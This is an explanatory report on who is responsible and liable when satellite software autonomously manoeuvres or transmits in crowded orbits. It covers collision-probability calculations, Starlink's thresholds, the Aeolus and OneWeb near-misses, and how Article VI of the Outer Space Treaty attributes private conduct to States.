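# Liability and regulation for autonomous decisions by spacecraft in shared orbits

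## Shared orbits and the four sets of rules that govern them

Space law makes States responsible for accidents in orbit and leaves each State to control its own companies. Diplomats negotiated its core treaties in the 1960s and early 1970s, when satellites typically changed course on commands from engineers on the ground. Software now decides when many satellites change orbit or redirect their radio beams, without a person approving each action. Lawyers and regulators therefore have to work out who is responsible, and who pays, when such a decision leads to a collision or radio interference.

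### Why satellites of different countries meet

About 17,000 active satellites orbit the Earth. *How many satellites are in orbit right now?* (2026), a page on the satellite-tracking site azmth, listed 16,931 on 28 November 2026, including 11,186 in Starlink, the internet constellation of the American company SpaceX. Other counts differ by up to about a thousand, partly because observers on the ground cannot always tell whether a satellite still works.

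Based on the figures in the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's *Satellite statistics* (McDowell, 2026), 94% of active satellites were in low Earth orbit on 17 September 2026. *What floats around, comes around*, a note from SIDC, Belgium's solar and space-weather centre, gives the usual limits of this orbit as 160 and 2,000 kilometres above the ground. Below that range the air is thick enough to drag a satellite down, and above it the satellite enters the inner radiation belt, which can damage electronics. A satellite in low Earth orbit circles the planet in roughly an hour and a half to two hours.

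Geostationary orbit is much farther out, 35,786 kilometres above the equator. A satellite there circles the Earth in exactly the time the Earth takes to turn, so it stays above one spot and a fixed dish can stay pointed at it. Broadcasters and weather services use the orbit for that reason. Geostationary satellites all travel in the same direction around a single ring at nearly the same speed, which makes violent collisions among them less likely. Their main conflict with lower satellites is radio interference. A low satellite that passes between a dish and a geostationary satellite can drown out the signal if both satellites use the same frequencies.

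Low orbit is crowded partly because of geometry. The plane of every orbit passes through the centre of the Earth, so two circular orbits at the same altitude but in different planes always cross at two points. Satellites in two such orbits cross each other's paths on every lap, whatever countries their operators come from, and only timing keeps them apart. The number of pairs to watch also grows faster than the number of satellites. With *n* satellites there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so going from 100 satellites to 200 raises the number of pairs from 4,950 to 19,900.

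A State also cannot reserve an altitude for itself. Under the Outer Space Treaty, all States are free to use space and none may appropriate any of it (United Nations, 2002). Operators with similar businesses tend to want similar orbits. Starlink flies between 480 and 550 kilometres, and observers expect Thousand Sails, a Chinese constellation now under construction, to occupy much the same region (Pultarova, 2026). Hugh Lewis, an astronautics professor at the University of Birmingham, told Pultarova that the safe course would be to keep constellations at separate altitudes, but that whoever arrived first would then shut everyone else out. That would be hard to reconcile with the treaty's guarantee of free access. Constellations also now shift altitude significantly from one year to the next, according to the European Space Agency (ESA, 2026).

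### Why a collision is never a private matter

On 10 February 2009, a working American communications satellite, Iridium 33, and a defunct Russian military satellite, Kosmos 2251, collided 789 kilometres above Siberia at 11.7 kilometres per second. At that speed, each kilogram carries about 68 megajoules of energy, equivalent to about 16 kilograms of TNT, and the satellites weighed 700 and 950 kilograms. Such an impact leaves clouds of fragments on separate orbits, each moving fast enough to wreck another satellite. In September 2026, McDowell still counted 770 catalogued pieces of collision debris in orbit, nearly all of them in the upper part of low Earth orbit, where there is too little air to bring them down quickly.

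A bad manoeuvre can therefore endanger operators who had nothing to do with it, possibly decades later. Debris falls out of lower orbits faster, but some is still there. McDowell lists only 35 pieces of catalogued debris in the lower part of low Earth orbit, while ESA (2025) estimates from its debris model that around 550 kilometres, dangerous pieces were about as numerous as active satellites, to within an order of magnitude. The figures differ partly because a catalogue includes only objects that sensors can track, and fragments too small to track can still be lethal.

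Fragments can hit other objects and make more fragments, a chain reaction known as the Kessler syndrome. ESA now holds that stopping this growth will require active removal of debris as well as better behaviour by operators. According to the same survey, sensors are detecting more and more objects that nobody can link to a particular satellite or break-up. This is also a legal problem, because an owner whose satellite is disabled by one of these objects may never learn which State to claim against.

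### What counts as an autonomous decision

Operators, the companies or agencies that run satellites, rely on ephemerides, which are predictions of a satellite's positions over time. A good ephemeris from the operator includes planned manoeuvres, which an outside observer cannot know from radar. A conjunction occurs when two predicted paths pass close together. Most conjunctions do not lead to a collision. Analysts use the predicted positions and their uncertainties to compute a probability of collision. If it is high enough, the operator may order an avoidance manoeuvre, a change of orbit intended to lower that probability.

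For legal purposes here, an autonomous decision is a manoeuvre or transmission chosen by software without a person approving that instance, even though people may have written the software, set its limits and monitored it for years. Decisions about transmissions include choosing a frequency, raising the power or pointing a beam at a new area. Autonomous manoeuvres create a problem for other operators because once software changes a satellite's orbit, the ephemeris they rely on is wrong until they receive a new one.

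Software can make autonomous decisions for a spacecraft from the ground or on board. At a control centre, it can assess a conjunction, choose a manoeuvre and send the command without human review. On board, it can do the same without waiting for a ground station. The location still affects oversight and evidence. Software on the ground is in a State's territory, where an inspector can examine it and an engineer can switch it off. If the software and its records are on board, a collision may destroy the evidence along with the satellite, unless the satellite has already transmitted its logs.

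Legal writing often blurs a separate distinction, between software that follows fixed rules and software that learns. A fixed-rule system does what its designers specified, such as moving the spacecraft if the probability of collision exceeds a set number. Pultarova reports that Starlink's avoidance system, for example, starts a manoeuvre when the probability appears higher than 3 in 10 million. A learning system gets its behaviour from training on data or from trial and error in simulation, and its designers may be unable to predict how it will respond to a new situation.

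A fixed rule triggers most automated collision avoidance today. McDowell's census lists 14,647 active satellites that can manoeuvre, and 11,114 of them, about three-quarters, are Starlinks, which move on a threshold that somebody chose. Most manoeuvrable satellites would therefore still have a fixed trigger even if every other operator had handed avoidance to a learning system, and there is no sign of that. Systems with a fixed trigger may also use learned components, such as a model that forecasts air drag.

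Research on spacecraft autonomy is moving towards greater use of machine learning. In the survey *Space AI*, Wang (2025) argues that rigid pre-programmed behaviour will be inadequate for many next-generation missions, where communication delays and the need for quick decisions rule out manual control. But Wang's example from low Earth orbit is automated conjunction assessment in constellations such as Starlink, and the learning-based guidance the survey mentions for rocket landings had proved useful in simulation.

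Much of the legal literature already addresses the harder case of decisions made by trained models. In *Space Liability*, a set of short essays for the International Institute of Space Law, Bratu, Makapela and colleagues open with a space object "equipped with advanced AI capabilities" and a shrinking role for human control, and ask who will be liable for the damage it does. The question is fair for future missions, but the scenario is misleading as a description of present traffic, where satellites follow fixed thresholds set by people. An investigator can read such a rule, ask why the company chose that number, and rerun the event with the same inputs. That is much harder with a trained model. Fixed rules can still surprise the people who wrote them, as when two satellites each dodge the other and end up on the same new path, but an investigator can trace the cause.

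### Four sets of rules

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the foundation of these rules. It binds States, 116 of which were parties at the start of 2025, according to the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025). A company has no direct obligations under the treaty, but the State must authorise and continually supervise what its companies do in space, and act with due regard for the interests of other States. When a State that took part in a launch enters the object in its register, it becomes the State of registry and keeps jurisdiction and control over the object. These duties are meant to prevent harm. The treaty also covers compensation, though only in outline, in a single article that makes States that launch objects liable for the damage those objects do.

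The Liability Convention of 1972 adds detail to that outline. It had 100 parties at the same date, and it too binds only States. The launching State pays compensation. This term covers any State that launches an object, procures its launch, or lends its territory or facility for the launch, so a single satellite can have several launching States. Liability for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight is absolute, so the victim need not prove fault. For damage to another State's space object in orbit, the launching State pays only if there was fault, which the Convention does not define. The Convention does not set rules for operating satellites, and any deterrent effect comes from the prospect of having to pay. It is debatable whether the Convention covers harm from radio waves, as Pedrazzi (2008) notes in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, because the drafters mainly had physical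 impact in mind.

Radio has its own set of rules. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency with 194 member States, maintains the Radio Regulations, a treaty on who may transmit what and where. The duties again fall on States. *International Liability for Damage*, a set of reform proposals for commercial spaceflight, describes how frequencies go to the State, which then assigns them to individual stations. An operator that wants spectrum has to go through an administration, the government department that acts for its State in the ITU system. The Regulations aim to prevent and stop harmful interference, which is interference that endangers a safety service or seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts a service run under the ITU rules. They have no procedure for paying the victim.

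Unlike the other rules, licences from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) are national law and bind companies directly. American commercial operators need one to transmit, and foreign operators need the FCC's approval to serve the American market, so its conditions extend well beyond American satellites. Although the FCC is a radio regulator, it also uses licences to address debris and collision risk. SpaceX, for example, files a report with the FCC every six months that includes the number of avoidance manoeuvres Starlink has made. These conditions are meant to prevent damage. A company that breaks them may be fined or lose its licence, but the fine does not go to the owner of a wrecked satellite.

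### Responsibility and liability

Space law distinguishes responsibility from liability. Responsibility is a State's duty to answer for a breach of international law, including breaches through private space activities attributed to it. Liability is the duty to pay compensation for damage, and it can arise without a breach.

Suppose that a company in State A operates a satellite under A's licence and proper supervision, after a launch from A's territory. At the end of its life the satellite falls back to Earth, and a fuel tank survives the heat and flattens a greenhouse in State B. State A is liable, meaning that it must pay for the greenhouse even though nobody broke a rule, because it is the launching State and the damage happened on the ground. Now suppose that A never licensed or supervised the company, and that the whole satellite burned up harmlessly. State B has no damage to claim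 for, but A is still responsible, meaning that it must answer for breaching its duty under the Outer Space Treaty.

Specialists disagree about whether liability for space damage depends on an unlawful act. Pedrazzi holds that it does not, but concedes that opinion is far from unanimous. Stephan Hobe, a contributor to the essays by Bratu and colleagues, defines liability as the consequence of an unlawful act. Pedrazzi has the stronger position on damage on the ground, since the Convention's rule on absolute liability does not require a breach. Liability and unlawful conduct are more closely linked in orbit, where a claimant must show fault, and a careless manoeuvre that amounts to fault may also breach the duty of due regard.

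Autonomous software complicates some of these rules more than others. If a satellite comes down on a greenhouse, it makes no difference to State B whether a person or a program chose the last manoeuvre. A transmission that drowns out an air-traffic service is harmful interference whatever selected the frequency, and an FCC condition binds the company before the satellite has made any choice. But for a collision in orbit, the Convention requires compensation only if a State or "persons for whom it is responsible" were at fault, which is harder to apply when a program, which is not a person, chose the manoeuvre.

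## How satellite software decides to dodge a collision

Even in the most automated fleets, people decide in advance what to track, how much risk to accept and how long to wait before an avoidance manoeuvre. A claimant who wants to trace a collision to a human mistake will probably have to look for it in those decisions.

### Tracking, screening and warning

The US military runs the main tracking network, whose radars and telescopes feed a catalogue of objects in orbit. Private firms such as LeoLabs also have radars. SpaceX has added Stargaze, which uses the star trackers on all Starlink satellites, according to Breaking Defense's *SpaceX unveils ‘Stargaze’ space tracking system* (2026). Star trackers are small cameras that show a satellite which way it is pointing, and they also catch other objects crossing the view. In August 2026 SpaceX opened the service to outside operators for free,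 according to SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026). Many operators also upload ephemerides (predicted positions) based on their satellites' GPS receivers. People decide whether to share them, and some operators do not.

Computers then project the paths forward and search for pairs that come close. The US Space Force compares every catalogued object with every other every 24 hours, according to *CAMmary*, a review of avoidance methods by Pavanello, De Maria and colleagues (2025). Ephemerides (predicted positions) from operators are screened separately every eight hours. Nobody could do this by hand, since an analysis cited in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) estimates that, if nothing manoeuvred, two catalogued objects would pass within a kilometre of each other every 44 seconds on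 average. People decide in advance what distance counts as close and how many days ahead to search, typically seven to ten.

When the search finds a pair, the operators receive a conjunction data message, a standard file that gives the predicted time of closest approach, both positions and velocities, and the uncertainty in each. Pavanello and colleagues describe these messages as proximity alerts that still need a risk assessment. A satellite in low orbit may receive hundreds a week, of which about two need a person's attention after automatic filtering (Luna, Ortiz Couder and Vargas-Acosta, 2026, *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance*). In 2021, the US military squadron then in charge also sent operators an alert if an encounter was less than 72 hours away, the predicted miss was under a kilometre and the probability of collision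 was above 1 in 10,000.

### The probability of collision

The next step is to reduce the message to one number. Satellites on crossing paths usually meet at several kilometres per second, and the encounter is so brief that both paths are practically straight. At 11.7 kilometres per second, the speed of the 2009 collision, a satellite crosses a 200-metre zone of uncertainty in 0.017 seconds. Analysts can therefore ignore the curve of the orbits and work on a flat plane perpendicular to the relative velocity.

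Three quantities matter on that plane. The combined radius R is the sum of the radii of two imaginary spheres, one around each satellite. The miss distance d is how far apart the predictions put their centres at closest approach. The uncertainty σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the error in their relative position, which this version of the formula takes to be equal in both directions. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability density at distance d from the predicted position is exp(−d²/(2σ²)) / (2πσ²). A collision happens if the true position lies inside a disc of area πR². Multiplying the density by the area gives

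Pc ≈ R²/(2σ²) · exp(−d²/(2σ²))

*A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions* (Ferrara, Schillinger Arana and colleagues, 2025) uses the general form, which allows a different uncertainty in each direction. The shortcut treats the density as constant across the disc, so it should be used only when σ is at least ten times R.

Take a combined radius of 5 metres and a predicted miss of 300 metres:

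| Uncertainty σ | Pc | Manoeuvre at a threshold of 10⁻⁴? | Manoeuvre at 3×10⁻⁷? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 8×10⁻¹¹ | No | No |
| 100 m | 1.4×10⁻⁵ | No | Yes |
| 200 m | 1.0×10⁻⁴ | Yes, just | Yes |
| 10 km | 1.2×10⁻⁷ | No | No |

The predicted paths are the same in every row, so only the quality of the data determines whether the satellite moves. Worse data raises the collision probability only up to a point. For this geometry, Pc peaks when σ is about 212 metres, then falls because the possible positions spread over such a wide area that hardly any of them lie on the disc. A low Pc may therefore mean either that the satellites will miss each other or that their positions are poorly known.

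Whoever supplies an ephemeris can influence the calculated collision probability through the uncertainty they state for it. Doubling the combined size of the two objects quadruples that probability. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* puts the combined size of two of SpaceX's V2 mini satellites at 29 metres, because of the span of their solar panels. People chose the formula and the sizes that the software uses.

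### The threshold

Software then compares Pc with a threshold that people set. The usual benchmark is 1 in 10,000. In its half-yearly report to the FCC on 1 July, SpaceX (2026) confirmed its threshold of 3 in 10 million, about 330 times lower, and mentioned further, unspecified criteria based on miss distance. The company's threshold was 1 in 100,000 in 2021, and Luna and colleagues mention a later one of 1 in a million. According to *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* (2026), public documents do not make clear when the threshold changed.

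When the collision probability crosses the threshold at ESA, several teams typically start preparing a manoeuvre, but a person still has to order it. In an automated fleet, crossing the threshold can start the manoeuvre. Oktenli (2026), in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*, objects that such a system turns a measurement into an order, based on choices that people made months or years earlier. He argues that one number cannot distinguish between encounters that call for different responses, for example when the other satellite has a crew or when the data are out of date. He does not want a person to approve every small correction, which he thinks could itself be dangerous at the speed and scale of present fleets.

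SpaceX reported that Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between 1 December 2025 and 31 May 2026, of which the first generation made 65,137 and the second 142,015. The annual rate per satellite was about 36 for the first generation, 46 for the second and 42 across the fleet. Including the 148,696 manoeuvres of the previous six months, the twelve-month total was 355,848. Luna and colleagues put ESA's average at about one manoeuvre per satellite per year.

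These counts are a poor measure of danger because they rise when the fleet grows, its orbits become more crowded or its operator sets a more cautious threshold. *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* recommends publishing the number of satellites and the threshold alongside them. The half-yearly count rose by 39%, but the rate per satellite rose by only about a sixth, from roughly 36 to 42 a year, so a larger fleet explains perhaps half of the increase. Most of the manoeuvres probably turned out to be unnecessary. If each of the 207,152 manoeuvres had removed a collision risk of exactly 3 in 10 million, they would have prevented 0.06 collisions on average. The true figure depends on how far the risk of each conjunction exceeded the threshold, which SpaceX does not report.

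### Planning, moving and publishing

A typical avoidance manoeuvre makes a satellite reach the crossing point slightly later or earlier. A short burn along the direction of travel puts the satellite in a slightly higher or lower orbit, where each lap takes more or less time, and the difference builds up with each lap. Changing speed by less than one centimetre per second 12 hours ahead shifts the satellite by about a kilometre. One hour ahead, the same shift requires a speed change about 12 times as large. Waiting therefore uses more propellant, but it brings better data and often shows that no manoeuvre is necessary. Ferrara and colleagues treat 24 hours before closest approach as the conventional time to act. SpaceX told OneWeb in 2021 that Starlink satellites moved about 12 hours before closest approach.

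Specialists differ on how much of this a satellite can do by itself. Pavanello and colleagues think that only the manoeuvre's design could realistically be done on board, and that the decision whether to carry it out will stay on the ground for the foreseeable future. According to The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (2022), SpaceX claimed greater autonomy in an August 2021 presentation to the FCC, saying that its satellites could assess risks and plan manoeuvres without human input, while people kept an oversight role.

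SpaceX's latest report suggests that the satellites still depend heavily on information from the ground. It lists 22 events in which a satellite failed to reduce the risk as intended. In three, an outage at Space-Track, the US military's data-sharing website, kept the warning from reaching the satellite in time. Twelve others came from inconsistent radar tracking, five from newly launched objects that had not yet been properly screened, and two from manoeuvring satellites whose operators supplied a poor ephemeris or none. By SpaceX's account, bad or late information caused every failure. No outside body has published a check of that account, and few other operators have to report such events, so there is little to compare it with.

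The operator publishes a new ephemeris for the next round of screening, preferably before a manoeuvre but otherwise after it. SpaceX complains that some operators stop uploading ephemerides for long periods or share them only when a manoeuvre is imminent, and that others publish physically impossible paths. A later section covers the FCC's requirements for its licensees on sharing ephemerides.

### Aeolus and Starlink 44

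In September 2019 ESA moved one of its satellites to avoid a satellite in a large constellation for the first time. About a week earlier, US tracking data had shown that Aeolus, an ESA satellite that measured winds, might collide with Starlink 44 at 11:02 UTC on 2 September (ESA, 2019). Starlink 44 was meant to orbit at 550 kilometres, but SpaceX was lowering it to test its propulsion. The Space Review reported that it had come down to around 310 kilometres, near Aeolus.

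ESA contacted SpaceX on Wednesday 28 August, and within a day the Starlink team replied that it had no plan to act. In a statement published by Business Insider, SpaceX said that the collision probability was then about 1 in 50,000 and that both sides had judged a manoeuvre unnecessary. On Thursday evening the probability rose above ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000. ESA's engineers prepared a manoeuvre to raise Aeolus by 350 metres and kept monitoring the risk. On Sunday, with the probability at around 1 in 1,000, they sent the commands. Aeolus fired its thrusters three times on Monday morning, half an orbit before the encounter, and made contact as expected about half an hour after the encounter.

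SpaceX had gone silent in the meantime. It said a bug in its on-call paging system had kept the Starlink operator from seeing ESA's later messages. So the known software failure was in the paging, and people at ESA made the decision that mattered. They could plan with some confidence because they had learned from the earlier exchange that Starlink 44 would stay on its predicted path. If it had begun to dodge by itself that weekend, they would have been planning around the wrong ephemeris. A Telegraph report in the NZ Herald claims that SpaceX switched off automatic avoidance on this occasion too, but ESA's account does not mention it.

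Holger Krag, ESA's head of space safety, said that nobody was at fault and called negotiation by email "archaic". In 2021, Rolf Densing, ESA's director of operations, told reporters that it had been a close call and that coordination "did not work very well", though he also said that SpaceX had since become very cooperative.

### OneWeb and Starlink-1546

The second case involved a working automated system, and SpaceX and OneWeb, which runs a rival internet constellation, still disagree about it. OneWeb launched 36 satellites on 25 March 2021. One of them, OneWeb-0178, was climbing past the orbit of Starlink-1546, at about 450 kilometres. SpaceNews reported that, according to OneWeb, US military data of 30 March predicted that the two satellites would pass within about 60 metres of each other on 3 April, with a 1.3% chance of collision.

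According to the chronology SpaceX (2021) gave the FCC, OneWeb first emailed on the evening of 1 April and SpaceX replied within minutes. The next day, SpaceX told OneWeb that the Starlink satellite's autonomous system was working. On a call that afternoon, OneWeb acknowledged that the uncertainty given in its ephemerides was too low, SpaceX offered to move its satellite manually, and both sides agreed to wait for new data. When they spoke again less than two hours later, SpaceX still wanted to wait, but OneWeb needed longer to prepare a manoeuvre and decided to move its own satellite. At OneWeb's request, SpaceX turned off automatic avoidance on Starlink-1546. OneWeb-0178 manoeuvred on 3 April. SpaceX says the collision probability had by then fallen below any threshold for action. The satellites passed 1,120 metres apart according to the US military, or 1,072 according to LeoLabs.

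OneWeb's head of government affairs, Chris McLaughlin, gave a different account. He said his engineers got no answer to their emails at first and were then told not to worry. He first told The Verge that SpaceX had disabled the system so that OneWeb could manoeuvre safely, which fits SpaceX's version. He later told The Wall Street Journal that SpaceX had said it could do nothing to avoid a collision, and had switched the system off for that reason. He also said that OneWeb's engineers would not accept a fully automated response: "We had no idea how it worked". After a meeting at the FCC on 20 April, SpaceX wrote that OneWeb had offered to retract its statements. OneWeb denied this and stood by its account.

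Both companies agree that the system was off. SpaceX's explanation is more detailed, and McLaughlin's first statement supports it. But both companies had commercial reasons to fight over the event, because SpaceX was asking the FCC for permission to move 2,825 planned satellites to lower orbits and OneWeb opposed the request.

The 1.3% figure is less alarming and less reliable than it looks, because understating the uncertainty inflates the probability when the predicted miss distance is small. With a combined radius of 5 metres and a miss distance of 60 metres, the formula gives 2.4×10⁻³ for an uncertainty (σ) of 50 metres but only 5×10⁻⁵ for 500 metres. SpaceX's defence also has a weak point. The company called the event neither close nor urgent, yet it put the probability during the talks between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, above the threshold at which its own satellites moved. If that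 figure had held and the system had stayed on, both satellites might have manoeuvred.

McLaughlin said in The Independent's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX ‘close call’ crash suddenly becomes much more mysterious* that an operator without automation "won't understand what yours is trying to do", a broader point that does not depend on who asked whom to do what. Yet the two companies had managed an earlier conjunction, in March 2020, by talking first and then letting the Starlink satellite dodge autonomously.

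### When both satellites dodge

Suppose satellite A is due to pass 100 metres below satellite B. There is debris beneath A, so its software plans to climb 400 metres, which would put it 300 metres above B. At the same time, B's software plans to climb 300 metres, which would put it 400 metres above A. Either plan is safe if the other satellite stays where it is, but if both go ahead, the satellites end up at the same height.

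Sharing plans promptly would reveal the conflict, but screening takes time. If both satellites settle their plans 12 hours before their closest approach and screening runs every eight hours, there may be time for only one more screening. A correction by either satellite then invalidates the other's forecast again and may create conjunctions with other satellites.

The simplest remedy is for one side to stay on course. Starlink satellites maneuver by default, and under a 2021 agreement NASA keeps its own spacecraft on course so that Starlink can dodge them. Outside special arrangements, SpaceX counted fewer than 20 occasions in its latest six-month period when another operator's satellite moved for a Starlink. This approach works only if the other fleet does not also maneuver by default, and no general rule yet determines who must give way. For satellites passing through Starlink's altitudes,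 SpaceX typically agrees instead that the other operator will act early and Starlink will act close to the encounter if risk remains.

Such arrangements depend on the operators talking to each other. China told the United Nations that on 21 October 2021 its crewed space station had to avoid Starlink-2305, which was manoeuvring continuously with a strategy "unknown" to the Chinese controllers. According to McDowell's analysis of public orbital data, the two passed within a kilometre of each other. The United States replied that its military had found no significant probability of collision. Both statements may be correct, because an approach can look dangerous to someone who doesn't know a satellite's plans even when those plans make a collision unlikely.

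In late 2025, a Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from another satellite whose operator was not sharing its ephemeris, according to Starlink. Five hours before the pass, the other satellite manoeuvred and cut the predicted distance to 60 metres. SpaceX's tracking service, Stargaze, detected the change, and the Starlink satellite moved away. SpaceX says this might have failed if the response had needed human approval, according to ISS Tracker's *SpaceX unveils space traffic management system*. That is a strong argument for autonomy when time is short, although SpaceX made it while promoting Stargaze. The incident also supports sharing ephemerides, which would have given both sides more time.

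A fleet may even disturb its own forecasts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation*, combined a mathematical model with tracking data on Starlink. According to them, a satellite that dodges an outside object moves closer to a neighbour in its own fleet, which then dodges too, and the disturbance spreads. In June 2023, a small NASA satellite, TROPICS-07, set off a chain of 22 steps when it approached. One piece of debris from a Russian anti-satellite test led to 27 extra manoeuvres, and the longest chain they found had 41.

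The researchers think the chains occur because each satellite responds only to its own most dangerous conjunction. They propose that each satellite take account of the neighbour behind it as well as the one ahead. In an emulation based on operational data, this made the satellites last eight times as long. The chains are plausible, but the researchers reconstructed them from outside SpaceX. The company maintains that the layout of its constellation prevents most internal conflicts, and its latest report gives no separate count of manoeuvres between Starlinks.

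### What is in service and what is simulated

NASA has tested a way for two automated fleets to avoid each other without phone calls or emails. Its Starling mission consists of four small spacecraft that can plan and carry out manoeuvres by themselves. After the main mission, NASA extended the project to test coordination with SpaceX's Starlink satellites. NASA and SpaceX built a shared screening service where operators submit their planned paths and quickly receive warnings. One operator can then claim responsibility for moving, so the other knows not to manoeuvre.

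NASA slides show that the Starling satellites are designed to compute the probability of collision and plan the manoeuvre on board, but to carry it out only after a hub on the ground has screened the new path. NASA's *What is Starling?* explains that Starling accepted responsibility in the test and then planned its manoeuvres autonomously. It carried them out in early 2025, according to ISS Tracker's *Making multiple breakthroughs in spacecraft swarms*. This was a real test in orbit, but an easy one, because one fleet had only four satellites and the side that accepted the duty to move belonged to a partner in the experiment. The test does not show what happens when both operators refuse to move, or when one of them does not use the service.

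Collision-avoidance software that learns when to manoeuvre is much further from operational use. Ferrara and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards software for good outcomes over many trials, to train a system to decide how early to manoeuvre. They compared it with a fixed rule of manoeuvring 24 hours before the encounter. On artificial conjunctions, the learned policy used less propellant in total and kept the risk at least as low. On historical conjunctions, it kept the risk as low and used less propellant per manoeuvre, but more in total. It may therefore have been too quick to manoeuvre on real data, which waiting is supposed to prevent.

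Luna and colleagues trained an agent for satellites in geostationary orbit. It avoided collision in 97.5% of 1,000 simulated episodes and failed in the other 25. A simple rule succeeded in 20.7% and a conventional planner in 27.5%. Those gaps probably reflect the difficulty of the scenarios and the weakness of the two comparison systems more than present operations, where fixed rules do not fail four times out of five.

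Pavanello and colleagues think machine learning could be useful for ground-based risk assessment, but still prefer classical optimisation for designing the manoeuvre. ESA's automation project, CREAM, aims first to build a system that supports human decisions. Both learned systems were trained on debris, which never changes course, so neither has had to respond to another satellite making its own decision at the same time.

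## When a State answers for a private satellite that steers itself

If a self-steering satellite forces a foreign spacecraft to dodge, any complaint under the Outer Space Treaty goes from one government to another. The government that receives it probably did not know in advance that the satellite would manoeuvre. Articles VI, VIII and IX determine whether that government must still answer for the satellite.

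### Whose conduct it is

AT&T's private satellite Telstar 1 was launched in July 1962, before the Outer Space Treaty existed, as Massingham and Stephens note in *Autonomous systems, private actors, outer space and war*. In the negotiations that followed, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for States, and the United States wanted companies to be allowed to operate there. Under the compromise in Article VI, companies may operate in space, but they need "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State", and States "bear international responsibility for national activities", including those of "non-governmental entities". When an international organisation such as ESA acts, the organisation and its member States that are parties to the treaty are both responsible.

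This is much stricter than the general law of State responsibility, under which a State commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it, meaning conduct treated as its own, breaches one of its obligations. The articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001 attribute to a State the conduct of its own organs and of bodies that exercise governmental authority. Private conduct counts only on narrower grounds, chiefly when people act on the State's instructions or under its direction or control, or when the State later adopts what they did.

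The International Court of Justice set a strict test for control in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but the court refused to attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States without proof that it had effective control of the operations in which they occurred.

Most self-steering private satellites would fail that test. American officials do not choose Starlink's manoeuvres, and when software chooses them, SpaceX's engineers do not direct the individual burns either. Under the general law, automation would give a government a good defence, but Article VI removes it because a special rule prevails over a general one. Massingham and Stephens read Article VI as attributing conduct to the State at a much lower threshold than effective control.

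A State is still responsible under Article VI when software steers a private satellite, because the article covers activities, regardless of who or what makes each decision. The activity is running the satellite, and a company is still doing that when a program chooses the burns instead of an engineer. In an essay on AI and space law, Martin and Freeland likewise hold that the duty to authorise and supervise applies even when a company uses AI agents. Bratu, Lodder and van der Linden (2021), in *Autonomous Space Objects and International Space Law*, consider Article VI as a possible remedy for the liability gap that autonomous spacecraft might create. It can be only a partial remedy. Article VI attributes the conduct to a State, but the complaining State must still show that the conduct broke a rule, and compensation has its own conditions under Article VII and the Liability Convention.

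Massingham and Stephens are more cautious about how this would work in practice. They point out that no State practice exists on whether or how to attribute an autonomous act by a space object. They also worry about a case in which faulty software drives a company's satellite into a foreign military satellite. Under a literal reading of Article VI, the company's State could be treated as having used force, even though no official intended or knew about it. Treating the event as a mistake might keep it outside the law of armed conflict, even if the State remains responsible for it. But they concede that it is unclear what counts as a mistake when a State never insisted on fail-safes. This worry concerns the consequences of attribution and gives little reason to doubt the attribution itself.

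### The "appropriate State"

The treaty defines neither "national activities" nor the "appropriate State" that must supervise them. Its drafters referred to launching in Article VII and registration in Article VIII, so they presumably meant something else by "appropriate". The usual candidates are the State where the company is incorporated, the State from which it controls its satellites and the State of registry.

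For Starlink, these are all the United States, but other cases are less simple. OneWeb-0178, the satellite in the 2021 dispute with SpaceX, launched from Vostochny in eastern Russia, which made Russia a launching State. But OneWeb was a British company, and Russia had no practical means of supervising the satellite's climb. It makes more sense to look to the State that can give the operator orders.

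Automation can split the operation of a satellite between countries. Suppose a company in State A operates a satellite on A's register but buys its avoidance decisions from a contractor whose program runs in State B. State A has to supervise the operator. State B may think it has nothing to supervise, since the contractor only runs a computer on the ground. If A's regulator inspects the operator but not the contractor, nobody inspects the program. State A is still responsible, because the operation of the satellite is its national activity, and Article VI does not prevent State B from being responsible too.

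Sales in orbit cause a similar split, because only a launching State can be the State of registry. If a company in State C buys a working satellite and C had no part in the launch, C would naturally supervise the new operator, but jurisdiction and control stay with the State of registry. The two States then need to agree on which of them can order a change to the software.

### Any private breach, or only poor supervision?

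Lawyers disagree about what a State answers for under Article VI. On the strict reading, a private company's conduct counts as the State's own, so the State answers for anything the company does that would breach the treaty if the State did it. On the diligence reading, the State answers only for failing to take reasonable steps to keep the company within the treaty.

The strict reading relies on the article's opening words. States bear responsibility "for national activities" and also "for assuring that" those activities conform to the treaty. If States had only the duty to assure conformity, the opening words would add nothing.

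Supporters of the diligence reading can reply that a duty to supervise would be pointless if the State had to answer for every breach however well it supervised. The equally authentic French text also supports their reading, because it uses *veiller à ce que* (roughly "to see to it that"), a phrase typical of duties to make an effort. They can also cite a 2011 opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea on the duty of States to "ensure" that the deep-sea miners they sponsor follow the rules. The Chamber held that a State must do its utmost but does not have to guarantee the result.

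The strict reading fits the text better. The seabed provision contains nothing like Article VI's opening words, and it expressly exempts a diligent State from liability. Supervision still matters under the strict reading, because a State that fails to supervise is in breach even if its company does no harm. But no international court has ruled on the question.

A State cannot sensibly supervise a large automated fleet by approving each manoeuvre. Starlink satellites made 355,848 avoidance manoeuvres in the twelve months to the end of May 2026, or one every 89 seconds on average. Spending ten minutes on each would occupy about 33 officials full time. A government could afford that, but satellites would have to wait for permission, and the officials would mostly be looking at the same data as the program.

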